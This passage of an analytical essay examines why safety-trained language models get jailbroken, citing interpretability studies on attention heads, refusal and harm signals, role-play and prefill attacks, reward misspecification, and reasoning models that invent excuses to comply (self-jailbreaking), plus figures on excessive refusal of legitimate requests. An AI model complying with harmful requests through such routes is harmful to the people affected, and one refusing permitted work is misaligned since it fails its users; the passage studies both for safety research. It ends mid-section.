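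Dutt and colleagues interpret the leveling off as a floor above zero. However, the larger model's rate was still falling at the highest budget, and some of the apparent floor could be labeling error because outputs were labeled harmful by a keyword rule. The test is evidence that filtering is imperfect, but it does not show whether the remaining harmful outputs came from strong pressure to answer or from missing safety training.

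### How a defender of the reduction thesis can respond

A defender of the reduction can say that a context is covered only if its margin is large enough. On this view, a margin of 7 did not cover a prompt with reference log-odds of +9, so the demanded opening exploited a generalization gap.

Whether this rescues the thesis depends on what makes a margin sufficient. To refuse with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the model needs

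m(x) ≥ L₀(x) + log [(1 − ε)/ε]

If the defender defines coverage by this inequality, a covered context is one where the model refuses often enough, and the thesis becomes trivial in the same way as under behavioral coverage. The definition also contains L₀, the pull toward answering, so the conflict is now part of what "coverage" means.

A threshold set in advance avoids this. Suppose the defender estimates that no prompt within the attacker's means can raise the reference log-odds above +9, and therefore counts a context as covered only if its margin is at least 15. The model should then comply with at most 0.25% of attempts in any covered context, and a prompt that succeeded much more often would refute the claim. But the defender has to know how strong the competing pressure can get before deciding how much coverage is enough, so it is hard to see how the defender can treat the conflict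 as irrelevant.

Another response is that graded competition is an artifact of the penalty. With a reward gap of 0.7, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the margin from 7 to 14, and compliance after the demanded opening falls from 88% to 0.7%. As β approaches zero, compliance falls to zero wherever the reward is higher for refusal, however likely the reference model is to answer, and rises to 100% wherever the reward is higher for answering. At that limit, every jailbreak comes from a reward that is not higher for refusal, which is close to the reduction thesis.

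This is a good argument about the limit, but the limit removes only the competition between the reward and the reference model. The reward can still favor an answer because helpfulness outweighed harmlessness in a context where the developers had trained for both. A very small β could also create new failures while removing old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model near responses that read as reasonable language and that the reward model has learned to judge. A reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

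It is uncertain how close current models are to the limit. Standard descriptions of the method in 2026 still include the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes practical training on human feedback as a reward score plus a KL penalty, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) says that researchers typically measure progress by the reward a method earns for a given amount of divergence. These general accounts do not establish which commercial models from 2025 and 2026 kept the penalty or what β their developers chose. A developer who dropped the penalty would still start from the earlier model and stop after a finite amount of training, so some of that model's tendencies could survive.

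The defender can still respond that real models are not at the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* found that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, earned less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same divergence. A simpler method, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to that maximum. The worked example assumes that the margin stays at 7 after the demanded opening. If training rarely includes such contexts, the actual margin there may be much smaller than the rewards would justify, and missing training would explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that chat models behave much like their base models after a harmful opening, which suggests that this often happens.

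This response weakens the prediction that m equals the reward gap divided by β, but it does not affect the equation L = L₀ − m, which holds for any trained model if m is defined as the measured difference between the two log-odds. Whether competition or a gap explains a given jailbreak is then an empirical question about how much L₀ rose and how much m fell. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) comes close to measuring this by scoring words that signal compliance against words that signal refusal as a response unfolds. The combined score was a more stable indicator across conditions than refusal words alone. But it tracks something like L in one model, and separating L₀ from m would require the same score from the reference model. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) instead examines the model's internals for changes that turn a refusal into an answer while the model still represents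 the request as harmful.

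## Whether both pressures are active inside the model

A model's behavior rarely shows whether a tendency to refuse was outweighed or never arose, because the model answers in both cases. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the internal activity that precedes the answer. If the cause is a pure coverage gap, this activity should either not mark the request as harmful, or mark it as harmful without a refusal signal following. If there is a live conflict, a refusal signal should be present while the model answers, but outweighed by a stronger pull toward answering. In the log-odds model, the safety margin is near zero for a pure gap, and substantial but still too small for a live conflict.

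### Patching, ablation and scaling

A language model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Each component outputs a list of numbers, called its activation, which researchers can record or change while the model runs.

Researchers often measure a concept such as harm by averaging a layer's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction, and the further a new activation lies along it, the stronger the harm signal. Adding the direction to the model's activations is called steering.

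Three other interventions test what individual parts of the model do. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. This identifies the parts that carry the difference between the prompts. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero. *Scaling* multiplies the component's output to strengthen or weaken its contribution.

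A component that stops an attack when amplified to five times its normal strength may contribute almost nothing at normal strength. Ablation is therefore more relevant here than amplification, because it shows what the component was already doing rather than what it could do.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

The most direct evidence that both pressures are active comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They paired each harmful request with a phrase agreeing to help and beginning a list of steps. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's message, but the attack succeeded much more often when the phrase came after the marker that ends the user's turn, where the model's own response begins.

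Deng and colleagues used patching to find the attention heads that mattered most to the difference between the two prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. They then set the ten most influential heads to zero, one at a time, while the model processed the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised attack success, and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered attack success.

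The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat when three heads of the same kind were changed at once. Amplified heads had five times their normal output.

| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
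| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak comes from competition between the model's drive to continue text and its safety training. The removal results support this better than the amplification results do. At their normal strength, the safety heads prevented many attacks from succeeding, so the model still had some defense after the supplied opening. The researchers sorted the heads by what happened when they removed them, which partly determines the direction of these effects. But the effects are large, and removing random heads changed little.

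Removing safety heads turns failed attacks into successful ones. This shows that refusal was active in attacks that failed, but the reply from graded competition requires it to be active in attacks that succeeded. The better test is to remove the continuation heads and leave the safety heads alone. This lowered the number of successful attacks by 30% on AdvBench, 23% on JailbreakBench and 24% on MaliciousInstruct. In the attacks that no longer succeeded, a tendency to refuse may already have been present and prevailed once the pull to continue weakened. But the grader also counted deflections and harmless alternatives as failed attacks, so the model may sometimes have lost track of the answer without refusing.

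Amplifying the continuation heads shows that a strong enough pull toward continuation can prevent a refusal that would otherwise have happened, but not how it does so. One of the continuation heads is in layer 13 and one of the safety heads is in layer 27, so amplifying the first also changes the input to the second. The stronger pull may have outweighed the refusal signal or kept it from forming.

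### A conflict in an unusual position

A defender of the reduction thesis can object that this jailbreak is a coverage gap. A user's text does not normally appear at the start of the model's response, and an attacker with only an ordinary chat interface could not put it there. Qi and colleagues found that safety training has little effect on what a model writes after a harmful opening. The phrase could therefore be harmless in the user's message and effective after it only because training covered the first position and not the second.

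This is a good objection to using the experiment as evidence of conflict in a covered context, but a weaker argument that safety training was absent. Llama-2-7B-Chat still resisted 84% of the AdvBench attacks, and removing its safety heads reduced that to 66%. A defender who calls the position uncovered must accept that a coverage gap can contain a refusal signal that is often strong enough to stop the attack.

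Supervised safety fine-tuning also reduced the weakness, lowering attack success on Llama-2 from 26% to 8% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. Deng and colleagues got similar rates, 11% and 10%, without changing the model's weights. They shifted its predictions toward those of a run with amplified safety heads and away from those of a run with amplified continuation heads. The same procedure with random heads left the rates at 24% and 53%. Both more safety training and a change in the balance between existing components therefore reduce the weakness, as would be expected if the model had been only partially trained for this context.

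The experiment covers only two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2024, each with about seven billion parameters. Deng and colleagues leave role-play, optimized suffixes and multi-turn conversations to later work. They also stopped each response after 32 tokens, reasoning that refusal or continuation usually shows early. A response that opens with a warning and then gives instructions would therefore count as a failed attack, and one that starts to help and then refuses could count as a success.

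The term "safety head" also covers different functions. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each AdvBench request was illegal or harmful. Llama-2 answered yes to 89.0% of the requests normally and 51.5% with its safety heads removed, so those heads seem to help it recognize harm. Removing Qwen's safety heads left its rate at 97.1%, while amplifying them fivefold lowered it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that Qwen's heads mainly produce refusals, which interfered with answering yes. Continuation may therefore compete with recognition of harm in one model and with refusal in another.

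### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that closes the user's turn. At the first point, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model refused them. At the second, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that it answered resembled harmless ones that it answered.

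With jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of attack. A detector based on the harm signal was 75% accurate at identifying persuasion attacks that had succeeded on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Qwen2 therefore often represented the harm in requests that it answered anyway. For those requests, this rules out a pure generalization gap in which the model fails to represent the harm, but not one in which it represents the harm and no refusal signal follows.

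However, a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt shows little more than that the jailbreak worked. In one of the study's tests, the models had to say whether a request could cause harm, and steering along the refusal direction made them answer "No". A reader pointed out in an online discussion of the work that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply elicit words that mean refusal. If so, a weak signal in a successful jailbreak shows mainly that the model is not about to produce those words. A push toward refusal could have been active earlier and been outweighed before the end of the prompt.

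*HARC* found that the signals also differ between attacks in Llama-3.1-8B. DAN suppressed only the refusal signal, while CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both. PAIR succeeded even though it activated the refusal signal. Its harm signal was lower than that of harmless prompts, perhaps because the rewritten requests resemble educational material. In Qwen-2.5-7B, successful DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high levels of both signals.

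These are that study's clearest signs that a refusal signal was present but failed to produce a refusal. But the study did not ablate the signal during these attacks, so it is unclear whether it was pushing the model toward refusal or only accompanied certain kinds of text.

*HARC* also found strong harm and refusal signals in the model's activations while it was writing harmful answers under DAN and PAIR. The paper interprets these signals as coming too late, after the prompt had already committed the model to answering. This is consistent with a conflict during the response in which the pull to continue outweighs the refusal signal. However, the comparison used the token where each kind of attack had its peak signal, so it does not show that the signals lasted. Under CodeAttack, the signals were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless responses.

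### What role-play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal through the prompt more closely. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into four role-play wrappers, such as a military intelligence task or a security exercise. With the wrappers, average refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4% across four models and two benchmarks.

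Let r be the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with it. The researchers measured how much of the original contrast survived as

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast kept its full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remained. The table gives the ranges for the later layers of three models on AdvBench.

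| Where measured | Role-play removed the refusal | Refusal survived |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not compared here |
| Where the response begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

Under role-play, the harm was still recognizable at the request, but the contrast was much weaker where the response begins. Even when the model still refused, the contrast was about 70% weaker. This looks more like a graded signal that sometimes falls too low than a refusal mechanism that is either on or off. The plain prompts to Llama and Qwen included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern without one in either case.

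When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing contrast at the start of the response, refusals returned, in some settings for every request. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These results show that activity at the start of the response can control refusal, though the researchers built and tested the interventions on the same requests.

They also tested a related intervention on held-out requests. Shifting Llama's activations toward their average when the role-play scenario is absent lowered harmful compliance by 54.5 percentage points. But steering against the scenario also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The intervention can therefore make a model refuse without restoring its ability to refuse only harmful requests.

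Adding rules and output instructions to the wrapper's scenario increased harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 points across the four models, while then adding a persona increased it by only 12.4. One would expect this difference if pressure to follow instructions matters. But the added instructions also made the prompt more unusual, and the study did not vary instruction pressure and unusualness separately.

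### Different attacks, different weaknesses

Some attacks, such as CodeAttack, hide the harm. The successful attacks in Jain and colleagues' artificial language also did this, producing activations similar to those on safe inputs. Role-play and some persuasion attacks instead leave the harm recognizable and weaken refusal. This partly supports Wei and colleagues' distinction, since they attributed role-play to competing objectives and disguised requests to mismatched generalization. PAIR does not fit neatly into either group, because it hides the harm in ordinary language but can leave a refusal signal active.

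A larger comparison doesn't suggest a single cause either. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict success from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. On attack types included in training, the best classifiers were at least 70% accurate on all five models and over 80% on three. Average accuracy on types left out of training was usually below 70% and often below chance. The activations that predict success for one type of attack therefore predict it poorly for others.

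Even one jailbreak can combine both weaknesses. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that had succeeded. Their method, LOCA, uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many directions that people can try to interpret. At each step, LOCA estimates which change to one direction at one token would bring the model's first-word predictions closest to those for the same request without the jailbreak. It then makes that change by patching and recalculates. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20.

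In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, a prompt that supposedly put the model into developer mode got it to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a direction that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack suppressed a harm-related signal and made the request resemble ordinary programming. The second effect looks more like misclassification than pressure to help with something the model recognizes as harmful.

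This explanation depends on the directions' labels, which can be unreliable. In an earlier layer, the final change that restored refusal strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that direction. The method also judges refusal mainly by the first token, which is the same for the refused and jailbroken prompts in about 10% of the Llama cases. Because patching copies activity from a request that the model refused, it shows what would have been enough for refusal, but not whether a weaker push toward refusal was already present.

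### Is the problem a gap in the link?

A defender of the reduction thesis can accept that the model can still detect harm in role-play and yet call the failure a coverage gap. On this view, safety training taught the model to refuse when it detects harm in plain conversations, but the link between detection and refusal did not generalize to role-play.

*HARC* tested a remedy based on this idea. It trained models to have strong harm and refusal signals together on harmful requests, and neither on harmless ones, both at the end of the prompt and during the response. It compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.1-8B and the share of harmless requests refused on a separate test. The PAP attack uses persuasion, and DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes.

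| Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Harm and refusal signals trained together | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

The gains fit the defender's account in cases where there is a harm or refusal signal for the training to strengthen. CodeAttack produces little of either signal at the prompt, and the model's resistance to it improved least. The training also made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, so a general reluctance to answer does not explain the results.

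But the experiment does not isolate the link between the harm signal and the refusal signal. The training objective rewards them in separate terms, so training can succeed by strengthening each one. A stronger refusal signal would also help if both pressures were active and competing. Ordinary refusal training, which does not explicitly try to connect the two signals, worked slightly better than this method against PAIR.

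The larger problem for the defender is how to measure coverage of the link. If coverage means that the model represents a request much as it represents other harmful requests, the role-play prompts appear well covered, since they kept 75% to 80% of the original harm contrast. Yet the models answered them, which would count against the premise that refusal wins wherever safety training covers a context. If coverage instead requires a strong refusal signal at the start of the response, the same prompts fall in a gap. But that signal is so close to the refusal itself that the explanation risks becoming circular.

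A refusal signal can be missing even when there was a conflict. Role-play instructions could suppress the signal in an earlier layer, leaving nothing to outweigh by the time the model starts to respond. In that case, the link from the request to refusal would have worked on the same request without those instructions. A low reading at the end of the prompt can therefore come from either an untrained link or a suppressed one.

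### How to distinguish an outweighed signal from an absent one

A useful test would be to rerun successful jailbreaks after removing the model components that normally produce refusal. Compliance should become even more likely if those components were promoting refusal but were outweighed, and should change little if they were contributing nothing.

Researchers should measure the result in log-odds, because the attack success rate has little room to rise. In the earlier example of a demanded opening, the model complied 88% of the time despite a safety margin of 7. Removing the components that supply that margin would raise compliance only to 99.99%, but it would increase the odds of compliance about a thousandfold. If the jailbreak were purely a generalization gap, removing those components would barely change the odds.

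The reverse test would weaken the components that favor answering without strengthening the refusal signal. If a refusal signal is present but outweighed, the model should then refuse explicitly. Researchers would need to count explicit refusals separately from confused or evasive responses. They should also apply the same intervention to harmless requests in the same wrapper. If the model refused those too, the intervention would be causing refusals by some means other than uncovering an outweighed signal.

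To attribute the signal to safety training, researchers would also need to repeat these measurements on the reference model.

Detecting suppression also requires comparing wrappers that are equally unfamiliar but differ in how strongly they instruct the model to answer. If the refusal signal falls as the instructions get stronger, the conflict is weakening the signal before it reaches the response. If the signal falls with unfamiliarity but not with stronger instructions, a coverage gap is the better explanation. The role-play study's scores of 0.09 to 0.14 are a good starting point, because removing the remaining signal would show whether it was still making those answers less likely.

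## Conflicts inside the training distribution

The second reply to the reduction thesis is that objectives may also conflict inside the training distribution. According to premise 2, models refuse harmful requests wherever safety training covers the context. If models answer some harmful prompts drawn from the same source as the safety data, premise 2 is false and a successful jailbreak no longer implies a generalization gap. Four kinds of case might show this: plain harmful requests that a model usually refuses, requests where there is a good case both for helping and for avoiding harm, plain harmful requests that a model starts to answer after further training on harmless data, and attack templates that developers have already trained against.

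A prompt can come from the same source as the training prompts and still be missing from the data. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), developers try to produce a refusal for each prompt in a harmful set, and a prompt drops out when no refusal passes their checks. If the model in training writes the candidate responses, the prompts it is most likely to answer will drop out most often, so the hardest conflicts could be rare in the data even though the developers meant to include them. The paper's remedies include retrying and pairing a leftover prompt with an accepted refusal that fits any topic. A defender of the thesis can therefore question any case that counts as in-distribution only because of its source.

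### Plain requests that models usually refuse

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). A language-model judge labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The 20 responses differed in label for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

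Models fully answered a smaller share of requests than this, because a switch between a refusal and a partial answer also counts as a change. Some changes came from the judge or the hardware. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Full compliance was least common at the highest temperature (3.0%), although Larsen suspects that some of those responses were too incoherent to help anyone.

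Premise 2 tolerates a small failure rate, and the standard training objective leads us to expect one. The defender can add that attacks do not work by exploiting these residual failures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) supports this claim with unsafe-response rates for different hazards. Without an attack, the rate was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for violent crimes therefore rose at least ninefold, while the rate for sexual content dropped slightly, to 17.67%. This suggests that failure rates on plain requests are poor predictors of failure rates under attack.

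An attacker can still exploit the remaining failures by asking again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behavior after an initial refusal, which they interpret as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". How well this works depends on how the failures are distributed across requests. An average failure rate of 1.56% could mean that models answer every request about once in 64 attempts, or that they answer one request in 64 every time. Repetition helps only in the first case, while the second looks more like a coverage gap around particular requests.

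Larsen's results suggest a mixture. With Llama-3.1-8B, 68% of requests got the same label all 20 times, while for 14% the most common label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. In one example, a model refused a request for harmful instructions three times, partly answered it nine times and complied eight times. That much variation exceeds any reasonable tolerance for error, so the request would count against premise 2 if safety training had covered it.

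But the unstable requests were concentrated where the harm is debatable. About 89% of copyright requests fell below the 16-out-of-20 mark, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Models complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Keyword matching assigned these categories, so the figures are rough, but the contrast is large. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while models do not reliably treat reproducing copyrighted text as harmful. If so, many of the frequent failures are cases where training never clearly taught models to refuse.

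### Requests where both sides have a claim

A question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from a student, someone planning a holiday display, or someone building explosives. Yuan and colleagues call such prompts dual-use. Refusing fails most of the people who ask, though an answer may help someone build explosives.

Early preference data already contained this tension. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained some preference models mainly on helpfulness comparisons and others mainly on harmlessness comparisons. Each kind did much worse than chance on the other set. Random labeling errors would only have pulled accuracy toward chance, so the two sets must often have favored opposite responses. The crowdworkers who labeled them were not asked to weigh the two values against each other on the same prompt.

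Recent studies measure both kinds of error. After Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own outputs to resist jailbreaks, the model refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in their tests. Those prompts were chosen because they look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals. The tests also checked only whether the model refused.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) varied how strong a claim users had to be helped by asking models to help them evade rules that were either legitimate or open to a serious objection, such as being unjust or absurd. The study also separated cases where helping would require knowledge that is dangerous in its own right. The last column is calculated from the study's percentages.

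| Cases | Helped, legitimate rule | Helped, objectionable rule | Increase in the odds of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge needed | 2.8% | 12.0% | 4.7 times |
| No dangerous knowledge needed | 7.1% | 40.4% | 8.9 times |
| All | 4.2% | 24.6% | 7.4 times |

By the study's standard, models wrongly helped in 4.2% of the cases with a legitimate rule and wrongly withheld help in about 75% of the others, so most errors were excessive caution. In the first two rows, a good reason to help made models much more likely to help, but they still usually didn't. Graded competition predicts this pattern, but the figures are averages over many models and cases, and nobody has shown that safety training covered such requests.

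Models differ greatly in how they respond to borderline requests. On the dual-use biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), all three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus refused every time, while DeepSeek R1 never strictly refused and sometimes gave partial answers. Among models that refused fewer than half of these prompts but partly answered at least 10%, only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers carried a safety-related reason code, such as concern about dual use. A partial answer is therefore weak evidence that a model was balancing help against harm, since the model may have left things out for other reasons.

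### An inconsistent verdict as a third diagnosis

A defender of the reduction thesis can respond that in these cases training gave the wrong verdict or several conflicting ones. If so, the model answers because the reward favored answering, or barely favored refusal. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, offer this as a general diagnosis of jailbreaks. For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the response that people judge better and y⁻ the worse one. The reward is misspecified at x if

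r(x, y⁻) > r(x, y⁺)

Developers rarely publish their reward functions, so Xie and colleagues infer the reward from how training changed the model. Their measure is

Δ = log [π(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x) / (π(y⁻ | x) π₀(y⁺ | x))]

They take a value of Δ near or below zero as a sign of misspecification. If y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer, Δ is the safety margin, m(x), for those two responses, so misspecification in this sense means that the margin is missing or reversed. In the earlier example of a demanded opening, the margin stayed at 7 and the model still complied 88% of the time. The reward there is correctly specified, so this diagnosis does not cover every conflict jailbreak.

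Xie and colleagues give two main reasons why rewards go wrong: noisy preference labels, and prompts that the training data did not cover. Uncovered prompts are simply coverage gaps. Noisy labels are different, because they can weaken refusal where the data are plentiful. In the standard model of preference data, if labelers prefer refusal with probability q, the reward gap is

r_R − r_C = log [q / (1 − q)]

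With β at 0.1, a margin of 7 corresponds to labelers who prefer refusal about 67% of the time. If they prefer refusal only 55% of the time, the margin falls to 2. With reference log-odds of +1 in favor of complying, the model's chance of complying then rises from 0.25% to 27%. Collecting more comparisons from the same labelers would not change this.

This response explains the failures but weakens the thesis. If training labeled a request inconsistently and the model often answers it, then refusal does not always win in contexts that training covered. The defender can repair premise 2 by saying that training covers a context only if it consistently favored refusal there. But labelers may disagree because each value gives them a good reason for a different verdict. The conflict would then be in the training data instead of the model, and calling the result misspecification would not explain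 why the labels were inconsistent.

### What OpenAI says should happen when values conflict

Whether an answer to a dual-use question counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the five are "frequently in conflict".

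The Spec settles conflicts between instructions with a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also used a chain of command to resolve trade-offs between the company's goals, which it said "can sometimes conflict". Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

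When a request crosses a firm limit, the model should refuse however good the user's reason sounds. For other requests it should use judgment, so an answer that a strict benchmark marks as unsafe may be what OpenAI intended. Only an answer that crosses a firm limit clearly shows another objective overriding harmlessness against the developer's intent. The standard training objective does not encode such a limit directly, so refusal is reliable only if the margin in favor of refusal exceeds any pressure an attacker can create.

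Mowshowitz also objects that in many of the new examples several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If OpenAI's training data resemble those examples, they could include few difficult conflicts even though the Spec discusses conflict at length. The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intends rather than of how its models behave, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

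### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied a failure that occurs without an attack. They tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers had made these models by further training safety-trained chat models on harmless material such as mathematics, science problems and code. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Phi-4.

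Yong and Bach tested the reasoning models, and the chat models they came from, on the 313 plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. They fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens and had a language model rate each final answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). They used a low threshold of 2 for both groups when counting answers as harmful. The chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models gave them 60% to 95% of the time.

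The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. When the researchers added a question asking whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Since every request was harmful, a model that called everything unsafe would also have scored well. The chains of thought are better evidence that the models recognized the harm. In 20% to 60% of the cases where a model complied, its chain of thought included an excuse the user had not offered, such as that the user might be a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also stated that the request was harmful or illegal.

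The models in these cases answer the plain request, so the cases are not conflict jailbreaks as premise 1 describes them. They are still relevant to premise 2, because the requests had not changed and the original models' refusals suggest that safety training had covered those requests.

The defender's best answer is that later training eroded this coverage. One of the models, s1.1-7B, was made by training a Qwen chat model on only 1,000 reasoning examples. When Yong and Bach retrained it with as few as 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, it refused over 95% of the requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning ability. That so few examples were enough fits the idea that the first version lacked a necessary kind of data.

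The original chat models had learned to refuse without a long chain of thought, so the responses in their safety data probably included few refusals that came after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The 50 added examples supplied such refusals. Yong and Bach also cite an earlier finding that preventing reasoning models from thinking makes them substantially safer. However, the internal signal for compliance had already changed at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning began. It was strongly negative in the Qwen chat model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B, so the problem was not confined to the reasoning.

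"Erosion" could also mean two different things. The later training may have removed the push toward refusal, or left it in place and strengthened the pull toward answering. The compliance signal cannot distinguish these because, like the overall log-odds L, it reflects only the difference between complying and refusing. Researchers could test this by giving the same reasoning training to a version of the chat model that had no safety training. If both versions then answered equally often, the push toward refusal from safety training would be gone. If the safety-trained version still answered less often, some of that push would remain but be outweighed by a stronger pull toward answering.

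Excuses also weaken the model's recognition of harm as it reasons. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach compared the self-jailbreaking sentence with a regenerated one that contained no excuse. The excuses raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm signal by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by −0.2 and 0.1. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse brought back refusals. A model can therefore recognize the harm when it reads the request, but less strongly by the time it answers.

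The repaired model still wrote excuses in its chain of thought in about 37% of its safe responses, but then refused. So an excuse was not enough to make the model comply once its overall tendency to comply was lower. This favors graded competition over the idea that the added examples only stopped the model from making excuses.

### Attack templates that developers have trained against

When developers train a model to refuse a known attack template, that template should be well inside the training distribution. The cleanest test keeps the template and changes the request, as Han and colleagues did when they trained on 100 harmful requests that PAIR had rewritten and tested on 100 different requests in the same format. It is much harder to tell which templates are in a commercial model's training distribution, because developers seldom publish the attacks they train against.

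Two evaluations from 2026 differ on how well template attacks work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* found that role-play, templates, and wrappers that put the request in a structured format were among the most successful attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that fixed templates almost never succeeded against those two models. Attacks that search for a better prompt as they go succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model. Fixed templates accounted for only 6% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 3% against Fable 5.

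The near-zero rate for templates in the Anthropic results is consistent with good training coverage but does not prove it. Developers may have trained against widely known templates and been unable to do the same for prompts that change during the attack, which would explain the results. But an adaptive attack has an advantage even if neither kind was in the training data, because it can try something else after a refusal.

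Measurement can also make safety training appear to fail. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. Checking the responses for refusal keywords gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language-model judge with more detailed instructions gave 2.7%. A template that seems to survive training may only produce responses that lack the usual words of refusal.

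Experiments with known training data give better candidates for conflicts inside the training distribution. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned with the smallest share of past-tense refusals still answered some new past-tense requests, though probably on few attempts. The unfinished prompts that Kim and colleagues studied are stronger candidates, because some kinds worked about as well after the model was trained on them as before.

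Training on a template often protects against new requests that use it. This would be unexpected if, as a defender of the reduction can say, training covered the template only with the requests it was paired with. The defender can better explain the unfinished prompts by saying that the model saw them in training but never learned to represent them as harmful.

### Which cases survive

The table shows whether each kind of case counts against premise 2 under three senses of coverage. No case can count against it under the behavioral sense, because an answered request is uncovered by definition.

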